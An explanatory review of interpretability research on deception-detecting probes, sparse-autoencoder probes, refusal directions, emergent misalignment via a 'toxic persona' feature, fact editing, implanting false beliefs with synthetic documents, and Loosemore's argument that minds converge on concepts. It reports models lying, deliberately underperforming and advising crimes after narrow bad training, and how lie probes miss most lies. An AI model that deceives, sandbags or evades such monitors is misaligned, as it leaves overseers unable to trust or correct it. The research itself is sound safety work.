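Training can make a system represent different uses of the same concept less similarly. Probes for ordinary truths scored 0.74 on flattering lies in the version of Llama 70B that had only learned to predict text, but 0.62 in the version trained to be a chat assistant. A probe that works at one stage of a system's development may therefore need retesting at the next.

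Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for the common part directly. They trained a probe on lies told in role-play, and it scored between 0.61 and 0.87 on three other datasets. When they restricted it to the right 8 to 15 of the main axes along which the role-play activations varied, it came close to probes trained on those datasets themselves. On reports about insider trading, for example, its score rose from 0.706 to about 0.93.

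Choosing these axes required labelled examples from the new dataset, and nobody has such examples for an unforeseen kind of deception. Yoo and Skapars therefore had a language model describe each axis and judge which ones were likely to matter elsewhere. This raised the score to 0.881 on the insider-trading reports, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on deliberate underperformance.

Another approach is to have the model play honest and deceptive characters and build the probe from the differences between them. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that this improved transfer between most pairs of datasets. Al Zami and colleagues tried a wider range of characters on larger models. On three of four models, the resulting direction transferred better than probes trained on a single dataset, but it failed on Qwen. When the lie was about what the model knew, the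 direction also responded largely to the wording of the reply.

Average scores make all these probes look more useful than they would be in practice, where false alarms have to be rare. Al Zami and colleagues set six detectors to flag only 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, and no detector caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. It is therefore not especially pessimistic to assume that a probe would catch 30 of 100 cases in an unfamiliar use.

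### Do sparse autoencoders make better probes?

If concepts are directions, a dictionary of directions should make probes more reliable, because a probe limited to a few meaningful directions has fewer chances to learn coincidences than one that can use thousands of raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising whether a headline had appeared on a front page.

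Researchers compared choosing among five ordinary methods with choosing among those five plus sparse-autoencoder probes. With plenty of clean data, the autoencoder probe looked like the best choice on 14 of the 113 tasks, but having the option slightly lowered average performance on new examples. Adding the probes also didn't consistently help when examples were few, unbalanced or wrongly labelled. When the researchers changed the inputs, for instance by translating them into another language, autoencoder probes often did worse than plain ones.

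One probe was meant to detect the phrase "living room". Its eight directions included one for mentions of living rooms and another for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant direction improved the probe's AUROC on the changed inputs by 0.024. So a dictionary can make a probe's mistakes easier to notice, even if it doesn't prevent them.

Autoencoders did worse than plain probes in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial activations with known features. The best autoencoder reached about 0.88 on F1, a score that penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, while plain probes for the most frequent features averaged 0.974. The shortfall therefore seems to come from the autoencoders rather than from testing for concepts a language model may not have, such as front-page headlines. But plain probes need labelled examples of the concept, and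 an autoencoder's dictionary can suggest concepts that nobody thought to label.

### Many directions for refusing, one for misbehaving

Much of the evidence on changing concepts comes from refusal, in which a language model declines a request. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction controlled whether models refused. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues searched more widely and found several such directions (*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, 2025). Some were independent in the strict sense that changing one left the others' effects in place. The researchers also found cones of directions, in which any mixture of a few basic directions affected refusal.

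In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, of incomplete questions and of requests that assume the model has a body. Each kind had its own direction. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Yet pushing the model along any of the 11 had nearly the same effect on how often it refused. The style of the refusals differed, with some directions producing a moral objection, for example, and others a confused request for more information.

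A shared component would explain this. Suppose the first of three numbers represents refusing in general, the second moral disapproval and the third confusion. The direction for harmful requests is (0.71, 0.71, 0) and the one for incomplete questions is (0.71, 0, 0.71), so their cosine similarity is 0.5. Moving 10 units along either direction adds 7.1 to the number for refusing in general, so the model refuses equally often but in a different tone. Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues found a small set of features shared by all the kinds of refusal and a larger set of specialised ones.

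However, the similar effects are weaker evidence than they look. At the strengths that Joad and colleagues report in most detail, models refused nearly everything, including harmless requests, and any two pushes that cause near-total refusal will look alike. They also report the same trade-off at lower strengths. Removing directions was more informative. Without the direction for safety refusals, the model still refused 30 to 50% of requests in several of the other categories.

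The best-known case of a single direction with broad effects concerns misbehaviour. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on bad answers in one narrow area, such as car maintenance. The model then misbehaved in unrelated areas. Asked for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues took these steps:

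1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the original model's activations.
2. They measured which features had become more active after the bad training, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They strengthened each of these in the original model and weakened it in the misbehaving ones.
4. They kept the ten that most strongly increased and decreased misbehaviour.

The strongest of the ten is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the misaligned models. Among the models they examined, the change in the feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Its activity rose noticeably when only 5% of the training data was bad, before their behavioural test detected a problem.

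But this feature doesn't control all misbehaviour. It made the model recommend illegal acts more often without making it less accurate, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire increased false answers. Models trained on different bad data misbehaved in different ways and activated different mixtures of the ten. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results with four openly available models. Strengthening single features produced misbehaviour in up to 62% of answers, and changing them in misaligned models returned the rate almost to normal.

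The findings on refusal and on misbehaviour are compatible, because many directions can lead to refusal and one direction can lead to many kinds of misbehaviour. The refusal results are more worrying for someone who wants to remove a concept, since switching off one direction may leave others that have the same effect.

Ying and colleagues add to the evidence that the best direction for reading a concept may not be the best for changing it. Pushing Llama 8B along directions specific to one kind of truth usually increased its preference for correct answers over wrong ones a little, while pushing it along the general truth direction slightly reduced that preference. They suggest that the general direction may be only a sum of the specific ones that the model uses. The effects were small, and the test contained only factual questions, which favours directions for factual truth.

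### Edited facts that don't spread

Researchers can also change how a model answers questions about a fact by editing its weights. If all uses of the fact rely on one stored copy, a single edit to that copy should change the answer to every question that depends on the fact.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, tested this with GPT-J, an old model with 6 billion parameters. For example, if the model were edited to believe that the Eiffel Tower is the world's tallest building, it should answer "France" when asked which country the tallest building is in. When the researchers edited the first of the two facts in an early layer, the model got that fact right 92.5% of the time and the unedited one 90.8% of the time. If it could combine them freely and the errors were independent, it should get 0.925 × 0.908, or 84%,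 of the two-step questions right, but it got 28.3%. When they edited the second fact, the same calculation gives 60%, but the model got 3.9%.

Their explanation is that the model works out the first answer in its earlier layers and needs the second fact in later ones, so an edit to the second fact in an early layer comes too soon. Putting copies of the edit into six layers raised the 3.9% to 39.8%, but it also disturbed many neighbouring facts that should have stayed the same. Some of the shortfall may be unrelated to editing, because the model had to answer without writing out its steps, which is hard for a small model.

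Newer editing methods have the same weakness. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for one of them, AlphaEdit, on 100 edits to facts about well-known people and things. The edits always worked when a question used another name for the same subject, but they carried over to only 21% of logical consequences. For questions that combined the edited fact with a second fact, the success rate was 48% for one type and zero for another.

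The editing method also affects the result, so this may not mean that models store a separate copy of a fact for each use. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared AlphaEdit with training a model on 40,000 invented documents that treat a false fact as true. One such fact was that people bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers then gave the models tasks that depended on the fact indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed to use the false fact. The models trained on documents often used it, and they defended it in arguments.

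A model can apply a new fact to many tasks if it learns the fact from varied examples. The training may have created one well-connected representation of the fact or changed many separate ones. Cases where a model applies a new fact to only some tasks bear on the same question. For example, a model taught the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but rejected it in favor of the true law when asked to find errors in a text.

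### The argument that minds converge on the same concepts

All of this makes reading an AI's concepts look laborious, but Loosemore has argued that it is mostly unnecessary for some designs. In a 2014 paper, he criticised scenarios in which a highly intelligent AI, told to make people happy, puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He thought this was a danger only for logical designs, in which one badly written goal can determine everything the AI does. In his swarm relaxation designs, weak constraints govern the goals too.

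In a forum discussion in 2015, Loosemore suggested that an AI could check its own plans by asking whether they give people a choice or force them. If a plan used force, the AI would consult people first. A critic asked how programmers would find this concept of force inside the AI. The AI's concept might match ours in many examples but differ in important cases. For example, it might not count psychological manipulation as force, since it can be done with text alone.

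Loosemore's answer was roughly this:

1. In a weak-constraint system, a concept is a large cluster of links to other concepts, and no single link decides anything.
2. Manipulation has links to intentional deception, which has links to harm and unfriendliness. The system will therefore treat manipulation as force without anyone having to list it as a special case.
3. If an AI's concept and ours don't quite match, one can build a new concept that combines both clusters.
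4. Any small group of links has almost no influence on the whole, just as a few molecules have almost none on a gas. So there will be no hidden case in which the match suddenly fails.
5. Different minds built this way will therefore tend towards the same concepts, and people won't need to understand the AI's concepts in detail.

He admitted that nobody could prove this mathematically, but he thought such systems might still be far more reliable than those with proofs. He wanted developers to monitor an AI's motivation as it grew from a simple early state.

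Loosemore's critic accepted that a concept made of many weak constraints goes wrong only if many of them go wrong together. That is unlikely if their errors are independent, but the critic had little confidence that they are. Loosemore replied that the constraints are small and extremely independent. Both agreed that they differed on this point.

### How correlation changes the risk

Suppose a concept consists of 101 constraints, the system follows the majority, and each constraint has a 10% chance of being wrong in an unfamiliar situation. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least 51 are wrong is about one in 10²⁴.

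Now suppose that one unfamiliar situation in 20 contains something that misleads most of the constraints at once. Each constraint has an 80% chance of being wrong in those situations and about a 6.3% chance in the others. Each is still wrong 10% of the time on average, and the correlation between the errors of any two is about 0.3. But when the misleading factor is present, the majority is almost certain to be wrong, so the concept fails in about 5% of unfamiliar situations, whether it has 101 constraints or 10,001.

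For example, an AI might learn what force is from cases in which the victims complained. Its constraints about harm, consent and deception would then all depend partly on complaints, and they would all fail together if someone were manipulated so skilfully that they never complained.

Emergent misalignment suggests that correlated failures do happen. Wang and colleagues found that training a model on bad advice about cars made it worse in many other areas, and that one direction accounted for much of the change. Like Loosemore's swarm systems, language models spread what they know over many small weights, and their developers don't write their goals as explicit statements. Loosemore could still say that they are a different design, because they run strictly forwards and don't settle into a solution as his systems do.

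Some of their evidence supports Loosemore's view, since good behaviour spread just as easily as bad. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to undo nearly all the misbehaviour that insecure code had caused. Connections between concepts can either spread errors or correct them, depending on the training.

### Do different models converge?

Some evidence suggests that different models represent concepts in similar ways. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work in which separately fine-tuned models that misbehaved had converged on nearly the same direction. This convergence is modest, because directions are directly comparable only between models that share the same units, such as versions of one original model. Vetter and colleagues provide broader evidence that bad training strengthened features for similar things, such as sarcasm, deception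 and manipulation, across four models. Joad and colleagues found the same overall arrangement of refusal in models from three developers.

The convergence isn't complete, as Al Zami and colleagues found when their direction for deceptive characters failed on Qwen. Loosemore argued that an AI's concepts would match people's, but agreement between two AIs doesn't show this, because it can come from learning from similar texts. Models that learn from the same stories may well share the same mistakes. When Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the source of the features that caused misbehaviour, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

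Loosemore's argument depends most on unusual cases, which comparisons between models rarely test. His critic suggested changing the context repeatedly to see whether a system's concepts still worked. This would detect common failures but not rare ones. A system whose concept failed in one unfamiliar situation in 20 would pass 50 randomly chosen tests only about 8% of the time. If it failed in one situation in 1,000, it would pass all 50 about 95% of the time, yet a widely used system would meet such situations very often.
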